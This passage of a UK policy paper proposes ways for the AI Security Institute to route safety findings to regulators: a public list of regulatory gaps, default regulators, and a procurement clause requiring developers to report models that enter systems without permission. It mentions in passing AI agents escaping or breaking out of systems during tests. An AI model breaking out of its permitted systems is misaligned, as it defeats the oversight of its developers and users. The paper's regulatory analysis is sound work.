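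A developer can ignore a published standard, and the record on disclosure is not encouraging. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, and at the Liaison Committee Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed (Byrne). If they meant it, they should not object to a standard that regulators can later make compulsory. A published standard can also gain legal weight without a new Act, because a court deciding whether a developer was negligent may ask what careful developers were doing at the time.

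The United States also has a voluntary framework, under Executive Order 14409, in which developers let the government test their models. Its advantage over any British equivalent is that most of the developers are American. The US government can also draw on classified expertise, and has enough influence over the companies to give them good reason to cooperate.

That influence makes the word "voluntary" misleading. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. These were presumably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the government had placed under export restrictions that month. As the title indicates, Rasser wants options between inaction and a shutdown. Regulators usually have such options, from requests for information to limited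 orders, but a scheme that rests on agreement does not.

Others in Washington want firmer measures. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies take six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, much as the government already does for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

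A hazard scale would be useful in the UK whichever body gets the powers. AISI could report that a model had reached a given level, and the law could attach duties to that level instead of to each new test. Agreeing where each level starts is the difficult part, and it is the first of the business committee's ten gaps.

The best option for the UK would be to give AISI the right to obtain models and incident reports, and to give an independent regulator the power to stop a dangerous release. An existing regulator could exercise that power until Parliament sets up a new one. Work on coordination and standards can begin before either change is made. Pressure to act is growing. Burnham said that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

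### A public list of gaps

AISI could show where a law is missing by publishing a list of findings that no regulator can act on. Each entry would give the kind of gap, the regulators AISI asked, their answers, and the power that would have let a regulator act.

The FCA already does something similar. It publishes a report on its "perimeter", the boundary of what it regulates, in which it describes harm just outside its powers and asks the Treasury to consider changes. This can work, though slowly. In February 2021, an FCA review recommended regulating buy-now-pay-later lending, and the rules were due to start in July 2026.

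An entry for the biological finding could read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A model gives a beginner useful help in making a biological weapon |
| Kind of gap | No law that applies to the developer |
| Regulators asked | Health and Safety Executive |
| Answer | It can inspect laboratories but not AI companies |
| Power needed | To require safeguards before release, and to stop release without them |
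| First listed | January 2027 |

The entry leaves out the model's name and the method, so it gives an attacker little help. It does reveal that no one can stop such a release, but the committees have already published that. AISI should ask the regulators to check their answers before publication, because a regulator that sees "no staff" next to its name may assign someone to the work.

### A default regulator

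Ministers could name a default regulator to receive findings that have no other recipient. Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI is well placed to choose one, and a letter would be enough to announce the choice. The regulator would reply to AISI within 14 days, put AISI's questions to the company even if it could not force an answer, and tell ministers what power it lacked.

A letter from ministers cannot give a regulator new powers, and a regulator may spend its money only on the functions Parliament gave it. Ministers should therefore choose a regulator whose work already relates to the risk, which probably means having more than one default regulator. The ICO would suit findings about escaped AI agents, because its powers can already apply to developers, including foreign ones. The Health and Safety Executive would suit biological findings, because it could at least warn the laboratories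 it inspects.

The default regulators' workload would be small. If AISI produced 36 findings a year, as in the earlier estimate, and one in six had no recipient, they would handle six between them. They would have to avoid treating a finding as dealt with once they had acknowledged it. AISI should keep each finding on the list of gaps until somebody can act on it.

### Conditions for government buyers

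Government departments buy AI services, so they can use contracts to bind foreign developers even when the law can't. They could require any developer that sells to them to accept a clause like this: "The supplier will tell the AI Security Institute within 24 hours if one of its models enters a system without permission, including during the supplier's own tests, and will keep the records for a year."

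That one clause would have covered both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three cases, if the companies had signed it. AISI could draft it once for every department, so that suppliers could not negotiate weaker terms with inexperienced buyers.

A department is entitled to know whether an agent it is about to connect to its own network has broken out of others, though suppliers may object that their internal tests have nothing to do with the contract, since British procurement rules require conditions to be proportionate. Enforcement is a harder problem, because the department can claim damages or end the contract but will hesitate to cancel a service that thousands of officials use. The clause should therefore include a smaller penalty that a department could realistically impose, such as a reduced payment.

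The government's purchasing power is also limited. The last Budget put another £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and only part of this will go to developers. The conditions would not apply to a company that only releases open-weight models and sells nothing to the government. But other large buyers, such as banks, could copy the clause, and the financial regulators could encourage them to.

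### Publication and regulators abroad

Publishing a finding lets people who have no role in any official procedure act on it. Customers can change supplier, the organisations at risk can protect themselves, and MPs can ask ministers questions. The public disclosures in the summer also gave the European Commission something to ask about.

When no regulator at home has the power to act, an institute should also look abroad. If a developer sells a model in the EU, AISI can send its finding to the AI Office, which could demand the developer's records and order changes that no British body can order. The order would legally apply only in the EU, but a developer will often find it easier to fix a model for everyone than to maintain two versions. If a result contradicted an American developer's published safety plan, AISI could also write to California's attorney general.

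Before writing to Brussels, AISI should tell the developer and the US institute, and check that its access agreement allows the letter. Some developers will see the letter as a breach of trust, and the White House might too, since it asked companies in September to withhold models from AISI. If a finding is minor, AISI should publish it without sending a letter. AISI should send the letter if a model on sale endangers lives and no British regulator can act.
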